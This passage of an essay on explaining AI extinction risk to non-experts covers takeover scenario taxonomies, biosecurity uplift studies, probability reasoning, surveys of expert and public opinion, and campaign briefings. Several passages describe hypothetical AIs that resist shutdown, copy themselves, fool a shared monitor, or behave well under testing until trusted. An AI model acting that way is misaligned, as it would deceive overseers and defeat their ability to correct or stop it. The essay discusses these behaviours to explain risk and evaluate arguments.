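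The chess comparison also works only for a listener who already believes that the AI would have some pieces, such as money, machines or people willing to help, and Denise was asking whether it would. A grandmaster with only a king can't beat her, however brilliantly he plays. A speaker who won't give examples is also making a claim with no visible support, which Yudkowsky himself warned makes an explainer look crazy. The comparison seems more useful after an example or two, as a reason not to treat the list of routes as complete.

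### Five stories and a checklist

Critch and Tsimerman sort their stories by asking who, if anyone, means to kill.

| Who means to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
| Governments | Drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation turn small clashes into a world war |
| A company or other institution | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a disease |
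| A few individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in a simulated world |
| An AI | Two AIs seize power, and later use the surviving people as raw material |

An AI intends the killing in only one of the five stories, so the list may help listeners who assume that harm requires a malicious machine. Critch and Tsimerman suspect that many people can see that such stories make sense but are embarrassed to raise them, and they hope that publishing the stories will make that easier.

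The categories in the table are defined to cover every way AI could be involved in the death of humanity, but that doesn't make any of them likely. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and some of their dates have turned out to be wrong. For example, the story about robotics companies has AI companies automating most of their own research in 2025, which was too early. The wrong date is evidence against that story, but only weak evidence against the category it illustrates.

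Sienicki and Sienicki tell no such stories. Their October 2026 paper is closer to an accident investigator's checklist, and it would suit a listener who found the stories far-fetched. For a sudden catastrophe, they ask for an explanation of each of these steps:

1. Something goes wrong, such as an AI pursuing a bad goal or a person misusing a good one.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
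3. Those effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. The survivors can't recover, or there are none.

Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI can break into a hospital's computers is evidence for the second step but very little evidence for the sixth, which speakers often skip. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone. Anyone who claims that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive.

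The checklist doesn't fit every kind of disaster. People might gradually hand over decisions to machines until they could no longer regain control, without any sudden catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this case separately and ask what would make the loss of control permanent.

They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and their equations serve more as labels for ideas than as formulas anyone could calculate. A newcomer who asks "But how?" and gets six questions in reply may feel that the speaker has dodged hers. She would probably do better hearing one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories first, so that she has something to test with the checklist.

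### What biologists know about the disease route

Parts of the disease route are easier to believe if you know some biology. A biologist already knows that DNA carries information, that a computer can store and edit that information, and that laboratories can turn it back into something living. To Denise, each of these facts might sound as strange as nanotechnology.

But biologists also know how often experiments fail. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that somebody still has to make and test whatever an AI designs. It quotes Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who said in June 2026 that "biology is complex" and that she wasn't seeing chatbots come up with brand-new ideas. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* expects AI to speed up some kinds of analysis without replacing expertise.

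Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience think biological weapons are rare because they are hard to make and work badly as weapons. Someone who releases a virus can't aim it, control its timing or easily protect their own side. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001. She thinks AI researchers concentrate on how AI could help somebody build a weapon, while people who work in laboratories consider all the obstacles.

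This is reassuring about terrorists who could achieve their goals with a bomb. It is less reassuring about an attacker who wants to kill everyone, because that attacker has no side to protect and doesn't need to aim the weapon. The weapon would still be difficult to make.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of how far AI reduces that difficulty. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial couldn't detect a modest benefit, and AI did seem to help people get started and make more progress. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model,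 perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The middle forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with middle forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, compared with 8 and 16 percent for the 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting.

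The virologists were surprisingly far off about beginners who had no AI, given that this part of the question was about laboratory work. This looks like the curse of knowledge, but with only 17 virologists, the gap between them and everyone else could be due to chance.

The trial also tested models that are now out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to warn against relying on inexperience to keep people safe. Biologists who know the same laboratories evidently disagree about how much of an obstacle lab work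 is.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, restock it and help when equipment failed, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Still, it is a good example for a listener who can't see how a program could do anything in a laboratory.

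Biologists have underestimated AI as well. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The middle answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, later testing found that it already had.

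None of these forecasts is about extinction. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000. Parry and colleagues' survey would also count an epidemic caused by a laboratory accident. When those forecasters learned how badly the beginners had done, their middle estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Nobody seems to have asked enough biologists to learn what they think in general about engineered pandemics. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* found three relevant studies, but no large, unbiased one. For one of the three, researchers invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only 46 took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Another, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026), relied on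 13 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. According to the post, they were very concerned about engineered germs but slightly more concerned about natural ones.

Many biologists may have no considered opinion about how their work could be misused. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) reports a survey of 127 life scientists at an American university in early 2022. Among those below faculty rank who were asked how often they had considered deliberate misuse of their own laboratory's work, the most common answer was never or almost never. Only 13 percent had attended any training on it. A biologist in the audience may therefore know exactly why an experiment would fail but never have thought about who might want to use it to cause harm.

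### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Any answer to "But how?" has to contain some detail, and every detail makes the story less likely. Five steps at 80 percent each come to about 33 percent, as with the five claims of the argument. If a speaker telling Denise a five-step story adds two more steps that are just as believable, its chance falls to 21 percent:

$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

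However, the longer story may well sound more convincing to Denise. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their experiments, some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, while others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates on average, which can't be right, because every flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America.

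The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine because it supplies a cause. People tend to judge a story by how coherent it is, and an added cause can make it more coherent even though it is one more thing that has to come true. Similarly, "an AI bribes an employee, copies itself and buys a robotics company" sounds more like something that might happen than the vaguer "an AI takes over", although it is only one of many ways an AI could take over.

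This seems to contradict Nintil's complaint that details put people off, but probably both happen, depending on the detail. A bribed employee is familiar, so the story is easier to picture, while bacteria that ride the winds and strike on a timer make it sound sillier. Either way, the listener judges the conclusion by a single story. If Denise decides that the bacteria have a one in a thousand chance of working, she has learned almost nothing about the chance that an AI could succeed another way.

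A speaker can make the same point with arithmetic. Suppose there are ten separate routes to catastrophe and each has only a 5 percent chance. Each one fails 95 percent of the time, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Listeners should be suspicious of getting 40 percent from ten unlikely stories. That figure assumes the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one succeeded doesn't change the odds of the others. The routes to an AI takeover aren't independent, because nearly all of them need a capable AI with a harmful goal that people have failed to contain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an AI ever exists, and that each of the ten routes would then work half the time. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 percent, because there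 is a 90 percent chance that no such AI ever exists to try them.

The same mistake can make people feel too safe. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which would miss a dangerous AI 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because safeguards often depend on the same computers, information and mistaken assumptions. If all three safeguards rely on the same monitoring program, and the AI learns to fool it, they could all fail together as often as one time in ten.

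## Whether more knowledge makes the argument more believable

Denise doesn't know how developers train an AI, how a program could hire a driver, or why a file with copies elsewhere is hard to switch off. Explaining all this to her might not make her believe the argument. The assumption that it would is an example of what researchers call the deficit model of science communication, which treats disagreement with experts as a lack of information.

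*Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls the deficit model simple and false. Scientists have seldom settled a question completely, and people hear about their work through organisations and media they may not trust. People also weigh their values when they decide what to do, and an explanation that suits one audience may not suit another. The lack of settled answers is an especially serious problem for AI risk, since the experts disagree and a speaker can't simply pass on what they know.

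### What science knowledge did for climate change

The best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from research on climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested people's knowledge of basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and their ability to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned. If ignorance explained a lack of concern, they should have been more concerned.

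The correlation between science knowledge and concern was −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, here a quarter of one percent. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project reported that the less concerned people got 12.6 of 22 questions right on average, and the more concerned people got 12.3.

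Values mattered far more. People who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and those who favoured social rank and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. People with higher scores were a little more concerned in the first group and a little less concerned in the second, so the gap was widest among the people who knew most. Kahan and colleagues found a similar widening when they asked about nuclear power.

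Kahan and colleagues suggest that this happens because an ordinary person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate but can lose him friends. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who admits to worrying about climate change might find his colleagues avoiding him. People who are good at handling evidence may also be good at finding reasons to keep agreeing with the people around them. Kahan and colleagues call this explanation provisional, and a single survey can't confirm it. If it is right, and worrying about AI became a sign of belonging to one political side, a clearer explanation could persuade that side but not the other. Kahan and colleagues recommend using speakers from different communities, so that nobody has to side with an opposing group to accept the evidence.

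Explaining the argument may still be useful. A test about electrons doesn't measure whether somebody has heard a particular argument. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model*, Besley and Yeo report only a weak relationship between textbook knowledge and favourable attitudes to science. They add that well-designed messages about risks, benefits or whom to trust can change what people believe, even when the audience only listens. Education sometimes outweighs values, too, as in *Forest Owners' Response to Climate Change: University Education Trumps Value Profile*. A general science course might not bring Denise any closer to the speaker's conclusion, but an explanation of how training works still might.

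### AI experts who don't know the argument

AI researchers already have much of the technical knowledge that Denise lacks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or lasting disempowerment.) About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

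Only 21 percent of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's summary gives 21 percent as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low because the remaining 16 percent knew a little about it. Some experts accepted the idea without being familiar with the term, since just over half agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

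The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. The relationship was often weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

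Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research more often than they disagree with it. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI and 80 aren't, and that 12 of the worried ones and 8 of the others read up on instrumental convergence. A survey would then find that 60 percent of those who know the concept are worried (12 out of 20), compared with 10 percent of those who don't (8 out of 80), even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

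The experts' jobs could also explain part of the pattern. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of Field's sample, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. They would know the safety vocabulary regardless of what first convinced them, and they work with people who share their concern. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from ignorance of how real systems work, but the evidence would be no better than the evidence that scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research.

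Field tested directly whether reading changes minds. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts' opinions barely changed, and the warnings didn't clearly change them more than the article did. However, only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read.

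About 90 percent of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. The experts rated their own familiarity, and nobody checked their ratings.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public book talk at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For instance, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

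Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the middle of each range. This makes the change look larger than it was for most people. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

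| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the argument. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little changed their answers, and all nine moved up. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of that would have been

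$$0.5^9 = \frac{1}{512}$$

so luck is an unlikely explanation. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and the chance of both moving down is 1 in 4. That is far too weak to show that experts find the argument less convincing after hearing it debated.

The people who knew least changed their minds most, as the deficit model predicts. But before the talk, people who already knew the argument well gave estimates no higher, on the whole, than those who barely knew it. If learning the argument reliably made people believe it, those who already knew it well should have started with higher estimates. A first encounter may raise people's estimates only temporarily, or this audience may have been unusual.

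The surveys measured how plausible people found the argument, how confident they were in their estimates, and whether they thought reducing the risk should be a global priority. Nobody tested whether the audience understood the argument better. Average confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had known a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares think this rise is consistent with people updating their beliefs. It is also consistent with the illusion of understanding that a smooth explanation can produce, and the surveys can't distinguish between the two.

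The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll. After the talk, the figure at Harvard was 96 percent. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the pressure to give the answers the speaker seemed to want. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may include some who left unconvinced. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, although the paper does report the results for experts, which don't favour him.

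### Experts compared with the public

On the whole, AI experts seem to be less worried than other people, which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't make the argument believable. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers nearly the same question the Harvard audience was asked, the median answer was 5 percent. The average was much higher, at 16.2 percent, because some researchers gave very large probabilities.

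Pew Research Center (2025) found that American experts and the public both wanted more personal control over AI and feared that regulation would fall short. But according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 percent of experts and only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. About half of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15 percent of experts. These questions covered all of AI's effects, including jobs, so the answers don't measure either group's views on extinction.

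*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public on how likely various developments were within ten years, using a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
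| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| can optimise itself | +58 | +45 |

Averaged over all 71 statements in the survey, the experts rated developments as more likely than the public did, but they were more sceptical about the outcomes that the argument predicts. However, each person rated only 15 of the statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, and most of the experts were in Germany. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 20 years could also have given a very low answer.

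Experts might find catastrophe less likely because they know more. Kestin and Soares mention another possible reason for researchers' low estimates: people who fear a technology seldom choose careers building it. Familiarity could also make a real danger seem ordinary. These surveys can't distinguish between the explanations.

Studies of how knowledge affects ordinary people's opinions of AI have had mixed results. Brauner and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who found in 2024 that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. They also cite Crockett and colleagues, who compared computer science students with the public in 2020 and concluded that education increases trust in AI and makes it seem less risky. Both findings concern AI risk in general, not extinction, and the studies measured different kinds of knowledge. Denise could learn more about AI from a programming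 course or from an evening spent on the argument about risk, and the two could change her opinion in opposite directions.

### The reasons people give

Researchers can also ask sceptics for their reasons. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

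| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | One of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will control it | 9% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 9% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
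| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The beliefs that people will always control AI, or that it would need consciousness, are close to the mistakes about software that can keep people from believing the argument. Two people also said that AI has no physical body. At most about 14 percent of those who disagreed gave any of these reasons. Other answers may reflect similar mistakes. One person thought danger was far off because a single product, Siri, couldn't reliably take down text messages. Many others said only that AI couldn't cause extinction today, which overlooks the need to prepare in advance.

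The most common reason is mainly a disagreement about priorities. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Others thought climate change was more urgent. Among younger people, 43 percent said other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people. Someone who gives this reason could understand the argument, find it fairly plausible and still support a law on AI, because the statement was only about whether the risk ranks with nuclear war.

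Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. Someone who dislikes alarming predictions might say that humans will always control AI, then find another objection when a speaker answers that one. The figures come from one short written answer per person and an online sample that doesn't represent the country, so they are a rough guide at best.

The same words can also express a misunderstanding or a disagreement. If Denise says "we can always switch it off" because she is picturing a plug, she has misunderstood where the AI would be. But 35 percent of the experts in Field's survey agreed with almost the same sentence, and presumably most of them know that a model is a file. An engineer might have considered copies, backups and an AI that resists, and still expect people to succeed in switching it off. Explaining data centres could change Denise's mind,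 but the engineer would need evidence that people would probably fail.

### Objections from people who understand it

Some critics are experts in the technology. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argue that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Intelligence helps an animal or machine pursue a goal but doesn't supply one. Humans evolved as violent primates for whom intelligence and dominance went together, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct.

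This is a good objection to the idea that a clever machine will naturally want power, but it is weaker against instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", while the argument for AI risk is partly that developers can't set those goals reliably. The example of elephants doesn't settle that disagreement. Experiments on whether training gives AI systems the intended goals would address it more directly than another explanation would.

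Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three further objections from the press and conclude that none is strong enough to dismiss the risk. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

One objection is that humanity would have many chances to intervene. People would first have to build a superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker advises, "don't build one". It would then depend on people for electricity and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy. People could refuse it access to weapons or shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people, break into computers and hide copies of itself, so the later chances might be useless. The best chance would come before anyone built it, but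 people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

Their reply to the later chances relies heavily on what a superintelligence could do by definition. A critic can accept the definition but doubt that anything fitting it will appear suddenly. If AI systems improve gradually, early trouble might make people wary, as Kraus expects. Knowing how training works doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about how fast AI will improve and how well institutions will respond.

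Another objection is that AI could endanger humanity only if people were careless, foolish or malicious. Society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, the objection goes, so it has little need to spend money studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. They add that separate research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger when somebody combined their work. A defender of the objection could call that a human failing too, but then every technological accident would count as one, and the objection would no longer be informative about AI.

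The last of the three objections is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and invading people's privacy. On this view, such talk also encourages investment and lets company bosses dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They grant that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk may call for different measures. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction. Unlike the others, this objection doesn't require the argument to be wrong. Denise could accept all five claims and still want the politicians she votes for to deal with fake videos first.

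Well-informed people can reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts p(doom) at 99 percent, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Records of prediction don't clearly favor one side. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows up a 2022 contest in which 169 people debated long-term risks, including AI. Some were specialists in those risks, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so Denise can't use their scores to decide whom to believe about AI.

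## Fitting the argument into the time available

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a speaker with three minutes has about 450 words. Soares's 13-minute talk at Harvard had room for about 2,000. The argument consists of five claims plus instrumental convergence. If a speaker divides the time evenly, each of these six ideas gets about 12 words in 30 seconds, 75 in three minutes and 250 in ten. A 30-second version can therefore state each idea but can rarely give a reason to believe it.

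### One argument at three lengths

With 30 seconds, a speaker could say this, which is 75 words long:

> Some companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything. They train it rather than writing its goals into it, and they can't reliably check what it has ended up trying to do. If that turns out to be something we don't want, it will have a reason to stop us interfering, and it may be clever enough to succeed. We could lose control for good, or even die out.

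The speaker has kept the claims that AI may outperform people, that training doesn't determine its goals, that those goals may differ from ours, and that people could fail to stop it. The remark about interfering is all that remains of instrumental convergence. The speaker has cut nearly all the evidence and the explanation of how software could act on the world. Denise would probably ask why a computer would mind if anyone interfered with it.

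Campaigners sometimes use the time for a warning and a call to action instead of an explanation. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has a 66-word version of the argument that defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. It warns that such an AI could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a way to control it, and that it could cause human extinction, and it calls on countries to prevent it. At that length, there is no room to explain how companies make AI or why it would harm anybody. Much of the argument is in the definition, because something more powerful than every nation already sounds uncontrollable.

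With three minutes, the speaker can answer Denise's question before she asks it. This version is about 440 words long:

> You may have used a chatbot to write a letter. Several companies are trying to build something far more capable, an AI that would beat us at almost any kind of mental work. They may not manage it, but one AI has already made progress on an 80-year-old maths problem. I'm worried about how they make these systems, because nobody types in what the AI should be trying to do. It starts as billions of random numbers. It reads "the cat sat on the" and guesses the next word, and if it guesses badly, a program nudges the numbers so that "mat" would have been a bit more likely. After trillions of these steps, the AI can hold a conversation, but nobody can look at its numbers and read off a goal. Researchers once trained an AI to get a coin in a video game, where the coin was always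 at the end of the level. It got very good at this, but when they moved the coin, it often ran past it to the end of the level. Until then, nobody could have seen the difference by watching it play. That doesn't matter much in a game, but suppose a company trains an AI that plans better than we can to get good ratings from customers. It might end up trying to help them, or just trying to get the ratings, and those look the same until it finds a way to get ratings without helping anybody. Even if it weren't conscious and didn't hate us, it would have a reason to stop us switching it off, because then it wouldn't get whatever it's after. It would also have a reason to get hold of money and computers, because they help with nearly everything. We might notice something wrong and fix it, but an AI that could tell we were testing it would have a reason to behave well until we trusted it, and companies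 that are racing each other have a reason not to look too hard. If we noticed too late, we could lose control for good, and it could kill us simply because we were in the way. I can't tell you how likely this is, and people who have studied it for years disagree, but I think companies should have to show that they can control these systems before they build stronger ones.

Most of the extra words explain how training works and why the AI would resist. The speaker still hasn't explained how a program could act on the world, and has said little about switching it off. So Denise will probably ask next how something inside a computer could kill anyone, or why nobody would turn it off.

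A ten-minute talk can cover all six ideas and still leave time for the disagreement among experts. The speaker might divide 1,500 words like this:

| Part of the talk | Words | Main example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI may outperform people | 150 | A company that wants more computing power can connect more chips |
| Training doesn't fix the goal | 300 | The program that learns how late Denise's bus will be |
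| The goal may differ from ours | 150 | The coin game and the customer ratings |
| Different goals lead to the same sub-goals | 200 | Fuel for any journey |
| AI could act on the world | 250 | Stuxnet, and a driver who never learns that a machine hired him |
| People could fail to stop it | 250 | Copies of the file on other machines |
| Why some experts disagree | 200 | Early trouble might put people on their guard |

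The part about stopping it could begin like this:

> Why don't we just switch it off? Today, we could. But a trained AI is a file, and other computers can run copies of it. Somebody would have to notice a problem, find every copy and have the power to shut those computers down. By then, hospitals might depend on the same AI, so switching it off could hurt people. And an AI that plans ahead could expect us to try, so its best plan might be to look helpful until we couldn't do without it. We might still succeed, because a company might catch an early version misbehaving, and then everyone would be more careful.

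That takes 45 seconds. Even in ten minutes, the speaker has to leave out most of the evidence and nearly all the replies to critics, and can't explain why a disaster would leave no survivors. A listener who has followed everything may ask what she should do about it.

### A 45-minute briefing

Halfway through one of ControlAI's briefings, a British parliamentarian told García Martínez, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." The briefings last about 45 minutes, usually with two staff members briefing one parliamentarian. The staff could say almost 7,000 words in that time if they did all the talking, but García Martínez advises against it because people who don't get a chance to speak feel ignored.

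The staff begin by finding out what the parliamentarian already knows and cares about. They read her past speeches in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and ask about her concerns when they meet. García Martínez expected briefings to differ by political party, but found that other things mattered more, such as whether the parliamentarian had studied computer science, had worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry.

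The Center for AI Safety gives similar advice and suggests how ordinary worries might lead into the argument. For example, someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control over her own life, which is close to the fear that humanity will lose control. That could be a good way to begin with Denise, whose nephew lost his illustration work to an image generator. But she may just want illustrators to get paid, and a speaker who mentions her nephew only to change the subject hasn't listened to her.

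The staff also replace jargon such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with descriptions of what the terms mean. The Center for AI Safety suggests saying "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment".

The order of the explanation matters too. After showing the parliamentarian the famous names on the *Statement on AI Risk*, García Martínez explains how companies make AI, and only then says that some systems may scheme. A parliamentarian who heard about scheming first would probably wonder who had programmed the AI to do it.

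Parliamentarians also need phrases they can repeat, because voters and colleagues will ask why they signed. García Martínez points out that they can't answer, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." Besides "grown, not built", she offers them a comparison with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, so AI companies should have to meet strict standards too. She warns that the conversation can drift into talk about bridges. A parliamentarian can also use the comparison well without understanding why an AI might resist its makers, and so may support regulation without being able to explain the risk.

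If a parliamentarian says only "That won't happen", García Martínez asks questions until she finds the belief behind it. The belief that a company's board would stop a dangerous AI, for example, often stays hidden until it blocks the conversation, and a speaker giving a lecture would never have heard it.

Finally, the staff ask for something specific, which for most of the campaign was public support for a three-paragraph statement. The statement contains the experts' warning about extinction, praise for specialised AI in science and medicine, and a request to the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Since the parliamentarian complained about going home aware but helpless, García Martínez has mentioned possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

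She keeps about 80 percent of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest. She tries new arguments on parliamentary staff, who more readily admit when they're confused, and she watches for the moment when a parliamentarian writes something down. Watching for notes probably helps her see what holds people's attention, but it's a poor test of what persuades them, since people also write down points they disagree with or want to check.

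### What ControlAI's numbers can show

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed the statement, which had over 100 supporters by February 2026.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, and that about 48.5 percent of the parliamentarians who weren't already supporters before their meeting had signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) also puts the rate at about one in two. Dividing 100 supporters by 140 briefings gives 71 percent, which overstates the success rate because some people signed without a briefing.

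The rate could have risen because the explanation got better with practice. But according to García Martínez, once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues to it, and parliamentarians found it easier to join people they trusted. AI was also in the news more. For these reasons, the same explanation might have won more signatures in 2026 than in 2024.

The account is still good evidence on some points. Several parliamentarians and staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but over 100 people did. García Martínez also relies more on what parliamentarians do than on what they tell her. They are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so a signature on a public statement is better evidence of support than a compliment.

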